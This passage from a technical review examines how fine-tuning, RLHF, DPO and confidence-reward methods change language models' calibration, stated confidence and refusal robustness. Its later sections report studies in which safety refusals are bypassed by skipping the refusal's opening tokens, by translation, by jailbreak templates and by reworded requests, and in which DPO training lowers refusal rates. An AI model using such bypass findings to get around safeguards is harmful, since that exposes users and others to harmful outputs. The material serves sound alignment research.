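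The DPO formula explains this. In the example with A and B, the best margin is finite because each answer sometimes loses. Over many passes, however, a model can memorise which reply won in each pair, and when a reply always wins, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. The ceiling changed neither the pairs nor the reference model, so the unlimited margin must have caused the extra errors.

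### When imitation does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) affected calibration more than reinforcement learning did. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions with example replies and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering multiple-choice questions. SFT generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data worsened it further. Applying RLHF to the tuned model did not significantly raise ECE, even after three passes.

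How much fine-tuning harmed calibration depended on the examples. Alpaca, whose replies came from an OpenAI model, did more harm than the same number of replies written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. After one pass through the volunteers' replies, calibration on the multiple-choice questions was better than before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's replies are too similar, and in a plot of the two datasets by meaning, Alpaca's replies form clusters. They did not vary diversity on its own, so this explanation remains a guess.

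Their result does not show that RLHF leaves calibration intact. They trained the RLHF model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and their SFT runs show that LoRA largely protects calibration. A proper test would compare RLHF and SFT with all weights trained, from the same starting model. RLHF also began from the Alpaca model, the worst calibrated of the SFT models, so it may have had less calibration left to damage.

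The theory of likelihood training is consistent with both Zhu's and Xie's SFT results, although they seem to contradict each other. Xie and colleagues trained on examples of the questions they later asked, so the model learned the right frequencies. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on something else. An instruction dataset contains one confident reply per prompt and few traces of how often such replies are wrong, so a model that matches it closely learns to sound confident too. Tülu 3's SFT stage, which also used general instructions, likewise increased the number of confident errors on trivia. Forward KL calibrates a model to its training data, so whether this helps the user depends on which data the developer chose.

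### Repairing confidence with a temperature

If reward training increases a model's confidence by a consistent factor, dividing by that factor should restore it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that simply adjusting the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. This adjustment changes the model's confidence in its most likely answer, but not which answer is most likely.

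The two-answer example suggests why a single temperature can be enough to restore calibration. Near-certain probabilities can still contain almost all of the original information about which answers are doubtful. Suppose the leading answer is right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time in three groups of questions, and a calibrated model goes through reward training with β at 0.1. The best possible model's confidence in the three groups is 92%, 99.8% and 99.996%. A temperature of 5.5 brings these back to 61%, 75% and 86%. For DPO, a temperature of 1 + 1/β, or 11, restores the original probabilities exactly in this example.

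Temperature scaling also works on newer models. Luo, Wang and colleagues fitted one temperature to multiple-choice questions with known answers (*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, 2026). This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 10.8% to 1.5% for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B.

A second method uses the base model as the standard, since known answers are not always available. Where the base and tuned models choose the same answer, their internal predictions are similar at every layer, and the tuned model is only more confident at the end. The method sets the temperature mainly by matching the base model's confidence on these questions. Where the two models disagree, their predictions separate sharply at some middle layer. Copying the base model's confidence in a different answer would make little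 sense, so the method instead matches how stable the two models' answers are across the later layers. Without known answers, it reached an ECE of 2.9% for Llama and 2.4% for Qwen.

These repairs are evidence against a strong form of premise 3, which holds that training removes the signs of doubt. On multiple-choice questions, much of the doubt remains on a compressed scale. Less of it may survive on open questions. Huang and colleagues found that 74.6% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were right, and dropping the least confident fifth of these raised the figure only to 77.7%. Changing the temperature would hardly help with these answers, since it barely changes how they rank by confidence.

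Repeated sampling didn't expose these errors either. When Huang and colleagues asked again at temperature 0.7, Mistral repeated its false answer 68% of the time. A calibration temperature fitted to one task may be wrong for another, because the amount of stretching depends on the rewards and the length of training, which can both vary between subjects.

### Confidence in models that reason

Base models can be badly calibrated even without any training on scores. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason step by step before answering mathematics problems, the models became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer among the 50 replies to each question was almost always right, but many of the replies often disagreed with it. If 30 replies give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60% on a question that it gets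 right.

The theory allows for this, because a model that needs to reason cannot predict its final answer in advance. To test the explanation, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's answers. Models whose answers were predicted more accurately tended to be better calibrated. Likelihood training by itself therefore does not guarantee calibration. Some sharpening would even help an underconfident model by moving the 60% it gives a correct answer closer to 100%.

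On harder problems, sharpening increases overconfidence. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Because ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, they also measured a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. That figure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was already very overconfident before GRPO and became moderately more so.

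When confidence is measured also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, and the second by GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes solutions and learns from the larger model's probabilities for each token. The study's confidence score is high when the model strongly favours one next token over the other likely ones. The researchers tested whether the score before any reasoning could distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, and whether the average score over a finished solution could improve a vote among many solutions.

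| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence tended to be higher on problems that the model then failed. After reasoning, the GRPO model was the only one of the three trained models whose confidence improved the vote. The SFT model's confidence was most useful during reasoning. When Li and colleagues used low confidence to abandon solutions early, on 30% of the usual token budget, the SFT model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 18.8% to 26.9%, while the GRPO model's rose from 21.6% to 22.9%.

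The figures average four tests, three of which have 40 problems or fewer. The score measures how peaked the next-token probabilities are, so it does not give an expected calibration error (ECE). Before reasoning starts, the score may mostly reflect how standard the model's opening phrase is. Still, all three models started from the same weights and saw the same problems, and the GRPO model ranked last at the start of reasoning and first at the end.

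## Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence in its reply, with a word such as "probably" or a number such as "60% sure". Users who can't see token probabilities have to rely on these statements. The model learns when to write "60%" from its training examples or rewards, as it does with any other text. The softmax doesn't make that number match the probability the model gives to its answer. Reward training can therefore sharpen a model's output probabilities and still leave its statements accurate, if the reward depends on those statements.

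### Hedging in words and covering mass

Hedging is a property of a single sentence, not of a model's distribution over sentences, so a model can hedge without mass-covering and vice versa. In the earlier questions with two possible answers, A is right 60% of the time. A model that says "It's A" with probability 0.6 and "It's B" with probability 0.4 covers both answers and has calibrated output probabilities, but every reply sounds certain. A model that always says "It's A, but I'm only 60% sure" puts all its probability on one sentence, which states the doubt accurately. Someone who reads a single reply learns of the doubt only from the second model.

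*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compares how decisive a claim sounds with the model's intrinsic confidence in it, measured by how rarely the model contradicts the claim when sampled repeatedly. A reply is faithful if the two match. By this standard, the second model's 60% is calibrated but unfaithful, because the model never contradicts itself.

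Current models do poorly at matching their hedges to their intrinsic confidence. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means that hedges are unrelated to confidence. One possible remedy is to train models to imitate replies with well-matched hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures how consistent a model's claims are, builds a dataset of replies whose hedges match that consistency, and fine-tunes the model on it.

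### Reward models that prefer certainty

RLHF can discourage hedging through the reward. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that RLHF models used more phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken it, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. A reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to strengthened ones, and even less to weakened ones. In the human preference data, strengthening phrases were slightly more common in rejected replies than in chosen ones. Annotators apparently marked down expressions of doubt rather than favoring expressions of certainty.

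Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the same bias with numbers. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts each with a better and a worse reply, and added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They then attached random confidence scores to the replies, from 7 to 10 for high and 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, whether the reply was good or bad. When the good replies had low scores and the bad replies had high ones, the reward models rated the bad reply above the good one much more often than before.

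To test whether training passes on this bias, they trained Llama3-8B with PPO in several ways. The table shows results for direct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and ECE on TruthfulQA. All the confidence figures come from the models' stated scores.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.461 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.425 |
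| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.548 |
| The same, corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.399 |
| The same, adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.349 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but for this model ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, probably because accuracy usually rose. The damage is clearer in the third row, where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the biased reward model rated the responses. There, ECE rose above its level after SFT, and AUROC fell almost to chance.

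For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues first fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones, then ran PPO with the same prompts. ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.222 to 0.121. Since only the reward model changed, its bias must have caused much of the overconfidence. But the AUROC stayed low, which suggests that the model mostly learned to state lower confidence in general.

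PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the reply, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$\hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the model states 90% confidence, a reply that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. Because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, a model that predicts its reply will score even slightly above average maximizes its expected gain by stating 100% confidence.

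The repair also works for preference training. Leng and colleagues further trained a DPO version of Mistral-7B on their calibration data. Ordinary DPO on these data reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.116, and DPO with added comparisons between high and low stated confidence reduced it to 0.051. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, applied DPO to long answers in which every sentence has a confidence score. The two answers in each training pair had identical sentences, but the chosen answer had scores from a fact-checking model and the rejected one had different, random scores.

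Newer reward models still had the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. A debiasing method reduced the problem in all of them.

### A reward for stating the true probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in RLVR so that it pays for accurate confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers, and then states a probability $q$ that its answer is right. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

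$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure for grading probability forecasts that dates from 1950. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows this for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

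| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The remaining $p^2$ rewards accuracy. Answering B, which is right 40% of the time, earns at most 0.16, so the reward gives the model no incentive to choose a less accurate answer whose chance of being right is easier to state.

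Some rules that reward true probabilities lack this second property. If the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome replaces the Brier term, an accurate "60%" earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues confirmed this problem in a guessing game in which the model had seen at most five previous draws. With the logarithmic rule, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which produced an ECE of 0.00 and no correct answers. With the Brier score, it guessed right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic rule did not cause this failure on real questions, but a reward for calibration alone did, again producing perfect calibration and no correct answers.

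### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training examples to include questions that the model should be unsure how to answer. The other columns show averages over six tests of trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model and training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
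|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, before | 16.4% | 0.79 | 47.8% | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B, RLVR | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B, RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 49.3% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Plain RLVR halved OLMo's ECE on the task it trained on, probably because its accuracy rose by 45 points, so the drop is weak evidence against premise 3. Higher accuracy may also explain the drop for GRPO in Xie and colleagues' comparison. If OLMo was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence rose from about 95% to almost 100% with RLVR. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, RLVR left OLMo's ECE at 0.48 and raised Qwen's.

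RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy on HotpotQA to within a point and reduced ECE on both sets of tests. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the additional reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLVR version of Qwen to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without that analysis, the RLCR version still had an ECE of 0.09. The improvement was smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR.

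These results narrow premise 3. Reinforcement learning can produce calibrated statements when the reward favors them, even without a KL penalty, which Damani and colleagues did not use. In the example with A and B, the best model under their reward always writes "A, 60%". It puts all its probability on one reply, as a mode-seeking model would, and that reply is perfectly calibrated. The model's token probabilities would still show 100% confidence in A, so a researcher who measured them would call the model overconfident.

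*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the reward encourages calibrated confidence but doesn't guarantee it, because training may stop short of the optimum and users may ask different kinds of questions from those in training. An ECE of 0.20 on unfamiliar tests is still large. On such tests, the Qwen model also gave contradictory answers high confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

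### Scores that bunch at a few values

Several papers from 2026 found that models trained with RLCR use only a few confidence scores, most of them high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, traced this to the scores the models already tended to give before RLCR training. When they sampled ten replies per mathematics problem from each of three models, fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5. Training one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

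Reward training has difficulty removing rare harmful replies because it seldom samples them, and the cause is the same here. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 999 replies out of 1,000 and 40% in the remaining one. The accurate statement earns 0.30 more reward on average. But the gradient multiplies this advantage by the probability that the model makes that statement, 0.001, so the push towards it is only about 0.0003.

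Wang and colleagues therefore added an SFT stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 replies to each question and gave each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, right replies get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which average to the success rate of 0.6 across all 50. The training set has the same number of replies for each target value. The model learns to state the target for every reply but learns to imitate the reasoning only in correct ones. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics tests and eight general ones.

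| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Imitation and reward training reduced ECE on mathematics by about the same amount, and combining them reduced it more than either did alone. The SFT stage helped because it spread probability over many possible statements of confidence, which reinforcement learning could select from. The SFT stage also reduced ECE for four other methods that reward accurate confidence.

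Ma and colleagues developed one of those four, DCPO. They argue that the training signals for accuracy and calibration conflict, so they apply the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests without CalibSFT, DCPO's ECE was 0.122 on mathematics, lower than RLCR's, and 0.324 on general questions, slightly higher than RLCR's. Restricting the reward to those tokens therefore had no consistent advantage in these tests.

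*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes the bunching to writing confidence as text, and argues that no redesign of the reward can remove it. CalibSFT broadened the range of written scores by changing the starting model rather than the reward, which suggests that text is less limiting than that paper claims. The severity of the bunching also varies. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an RLCR model trained on mathematics almost never stated very low confidence, whereas Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model used the full range. The missing paragraphs in HotpotQA may have made doubtful questions easier to recognise.

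### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same mathematics problems. One method, which asks for confidence before the answer, gave a 30-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall but almost nothing about which answers were wrong.

The researchers' own method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with the success rate of all its sampled attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and the reward compares this with the result. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the second estimate had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797. RLCR did about as well in that model, with 0.029 and 0.807,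 but worse in a 7-billion-parameter model, where its ECE was 0.092 and CALIBER's was 0.028. These figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which checkpoint to report.

On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the smaller model was right only 5% of the time. Its ECE there was 0.789 after RLVR, 0.546 after RLCR and 0.296 after CALIBER. Even after CALIBER, its stated confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

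### Scores that depend on the wording

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object that such methods calibrate "a reporting interface" rather than the model's uncertainty about the answer. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B with RLCR, the model gave different confidence scores when it worded the same answer differently.

An alternative to RLCR drops stated confidence and rewards correct replies for agreeing with the model's other replies to the same question, and wrong replies for disagreeing with them. The spread of sampled answers then measures the model's doubt. Across four sets of questions, the Llama model's average expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.186 after RLVR, 0.163 after RLCR and 0.108 with the new reward. Reward training can thus also teach a model to hedge by spreading probability over different answers to questions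 it tends to get wrong. However, a user has to sample several answers to see this doubt, while a model trained with RLCR states its confidence in a single answer.

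## Refusals that give way under small changes

According to premise 4, training on scores causes refusals that fail when a harmful request is worded unusually. Many refusals are this brittle. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to give a safe reply to 2.5% of harmful requests in English, 22.5% of the same requests in Italian and 69.5% in Swahili. But SFT alone can also produce brittle refusals, and in several comparisons they were more brittle than those produced by preference or reward training.

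### Refusals that rest on a few words

A refusal is shallow if the model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes safety-trained models as differing from their base models almost only in those tokens. If something bypasses them, the model behaves much as it did before safety training.

An example shows why training can stop after changing only how replies open. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 5% of the time. It continues to refuse after 98% of those openings, and it switches to a refusal after 1% of compliant openings. If training raises the share of refusal openings to 99% and changes nothing else, the model refuses 97% of the time. But once a reply has begun to comply, the chance of a refusal is still 1%.

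SFT on ordinary refusals does not directly address that 1%. Every example reply opens with a refusal, so the training data contains no reply that starts to comply and then stops.

The RLHF objective does cover such replies. Suppose the reward is 1 for any reply that ends in a refusal, even after a compliant opening, and 0 for a harmful one. Suppose also that the model recovers from 1% of compliant openings before RLHF. The model that maximizes the objective then recovers from 99.6% of them at β = 0.1 and 7% at β = 0.5. Strong reward training should therefore, in theory, make refusals deeper than imitation does, but recoveries may be too rare for training to reinforce. If 1% of the initial model's openings comply, only one sampled reply in 10,000 contains a recovery.

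*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also traces shallow refusals to the way models learn to generate text one token at a time, with each token following from the ones before. One remedy is to have the model assess the request before it commits to a decision, as in *ShallowDefend*. Safety training changes that model's token probabilities throughout the assessment, and most of all near the decision. The reply still depends on that single decision, since overwriting it made replies safer or less safe.

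### Shallow refusals from imitation

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained small models by SFT on two datasets of nearly equal length. In the first, 240 harmful requests with plain refusals made up 9% of the tokens, and the rest was ordinary conversations. The second paired the same requests with refusals that a large model wrote in the role of a fictional person of strong moral character. Most of the rest was that person's answers to questionnaires about personality and values, along with everyday situations based on the same questions.

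They then tested the models on three sets of harmful requests, first normally and then with the opening words of the refusal bypassed. The table gives the average percentage of requests that led to a harmful reply.

| Model | No added training, bypassed | Plain refusals, usual test | Plain refusals, bypassed | Safe role, usual test | Safe role, bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 70.4 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 0.9 | 16.5 |
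| Gemma2-2B | 75.9 | 6.5 | 65.1 | 1.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6 | 2.0 | 41.3 | 1.2 | 19.6 |
| LRC-4B | 24.7 | 0.2 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 0.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

SFT on plain refusals made Llama look safe in the usual test, but its failure rate rose almost fourteenfold when the test bypassed the opening of the response. Llama's training here included no preference or reward training, so a mode-seeking objective can't have caused the rise. Training on the safe-role data with the same likelihood loss cut the failure rate by more than half in all four base models, so the depth of a refusal depends heavily on the training examples.

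The pattern is less clear in the two instruction-tuned models. Safe-role training made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more brittle than training on plain refusals did. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a failure rate of only 2.0% to begin with, and SFT on plain refusals raised it to 6.7%. Its developer had used several training methods, so it isn't clear which one had made its refusals deep.

Llama also gave more harmful replies when requests were placed inside templates meant to get round refusals. After SFT on plain refusals, it gave harmful replies to 2.5% of direct requests from a Chinese test set, but to 37.0% when the requests were in templates. After safe-role training, the rates were 1.5% and 27.0%, a smaller improvement than in the test that bypassed the opening.

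The amount of ordinary conversation in the data also mattered. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the same plain refusals but less than half as many conversations, its failure rate with the opening bypassed was 11.0% instead of 41.3%, though it also complied with fewer harmless requests.

Pang and colleagues included one RLHF run, on LRC-4B. It left the model's average failure rate on the standard safety tests at about 37%, but raised the failure rate when the opening was bypassed from 24.7% to 52.4%. To save computation, they used only 1% of the official dataset and trained for under four minutes on four processors, so the result is more a warning about underpowered RLHF than evidence about the objective.

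### Preference training on reworded requests

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse: ordinary SFT, SFT on replies that reason about whether a request is harmful before answering it, and ORPO. ORPO is a preference method that adds a term to the SFT loss to raise the odds of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one.

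They tested the models on 2,000 deliberately reworded harmful requests from WildJailbreak and on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which present requests in seven forms, including role-play and encoded text. The table shows the percentage that drew harmful replies.

| Model and test | Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
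| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildJailbreak | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, StrongREJECT | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrongREJECT | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

ORPO had the lowest rate in every row, though on StrongREJECT its lead over SFT with reasoning for Qwen is well within the margin of error. It also refused fewer harmless requests than ordinary SFT did. The preference method gave the least brittle refusals and plain imitation usually gave the most brittle, which is the reverse of what premise 4 predicts.

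The training data is matched only between the two SFT methods, though the paper describes it as matched. Both SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO used 11,179 prompts with paired replies, apparently all from the safety dataset. ORPO therefore trained on more safety examples, and its data also included harmful replies labelled as worse. ORPO is also not a clean example of mode-seeking, because it keeps the SFT loss, which is a forward KL, and has no reference model and so no reverse-KL penalty.

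The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is easier to interpret because both use the same objective. Adding reasoning to the examples cut Llama's failure rate on StrongREJECT from 34.3% to 6.7% but made little difference on WildJailbreak, so reasoning helped with only some changes of form.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the network components behind each refusal. In Llama, one attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, worked against refusal. Its effect was more than twice as strong after SFT as after ORPO, which they think may explain why SFT was more brittle. Qwen's refusals depended little on attention heads under any method, so the explanation doesn't apply to all models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions more generally that finding a localised refusal component doesn't show that a model's safety as a whole is a surface filter.

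### How DPO can make a refusal less likely

A weakness of DPO, a preference-training method, is that its loss can fall while both the chosen and rejected replies become less likely. This happens because the loss depends only on how much the chosen reply's probability has grown relative to the rejected one's. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the chosen reply's probability.

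In one of their examples, a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Suppose the model starts with the probabilities in the first row of the table below, and "Yes" is the only other possible answer.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 |
| Intended result | 84.3% | 5.7% | 10% | 14.8 |
| Displaced result | 43.5% | 2.9% | 53.6% | 14.8 |

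The two results have the same ratio and so the same DPO loss, about 0.60 at β = 0.1, down from 0.69. But in the displaced result the model usually gives the opposite of the answer it was supposed to learn. The preference pair contains no information about "Yes". An RLHF reward model could give "Yes" a low score, and the RLHF objective would then penalize the model each time it produced that answer.

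Reversing the KL penalty wouldn't prevent the displacement. In the forward-KL version of DPO from *Beyond Reverse KL*, the displaced result has a lower loss (0.35) than the intended one (0.49), because "Never" is rarer in the displaced result.

### Where the lost probability goes

A language model computes each token's score by multiplying a vector $h$, which represents the text so far, by a vector $W_z$ for the token $z$. When the replies are single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. The score of any other token then changes in proportion to

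$$W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first measuring how negative the word is and the second how casual. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" is the more negative word. A step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 2. After the softmax, the probabilities are those in the last row of the table. (The calculation holds the token vectors fixed. Training also changes those, which pushes the chosen token up.)

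Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They trained each model by DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

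When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the chosen one could still lose probability, but mostly to harmless variants. Llama's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the rejected answer was "No", and the words that gained probability included lowercase "yes". Each run had one prompt and one-word answers, so the drop can't be due to conflicting examples or reply length.

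For longer replies, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen reply and $H_r$ the sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

and a higher value means more similar replies. They trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the chosen replies lost probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen replies gained. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict displacement.

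### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement is most dangerous when a model already refuses most harmful requests. Razin and colleagues had each of two such models write two replies to every harmful prompt from SORRY-Bench. They used a judge model to label the replies and ranked refusals above other replies. For more than 70% of prompts, both replies were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

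Both models were trained only to refuse, with no examples meant to keep them helpful. Even so, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Two refusals in a pair are similar to each other, like "No" and "Never", and some of the probability they lost went to harmful replies.

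The failure differs from the one in premise 4 because the models refused less often even when the wording matched the training wording.

Whether this happened depended on the choice of pairs. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. DPO on a separate set of human-labeled replies from many models also caused no displacement. Adding an SFT term to the original loss prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The SFT term helps because it rewards raising the probability of the chosen refusal, which DPO's margin does not constrain.

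Work from 2026 treats displacement as a common side effect of DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both replies towards zero, and proposes a different kind of divergence to prevent it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that, in a small model, the lost probability moved to outputs the model already strongly favoured. This resembles mode-seeking, but the modes are those of the current model and may not have a high reward.

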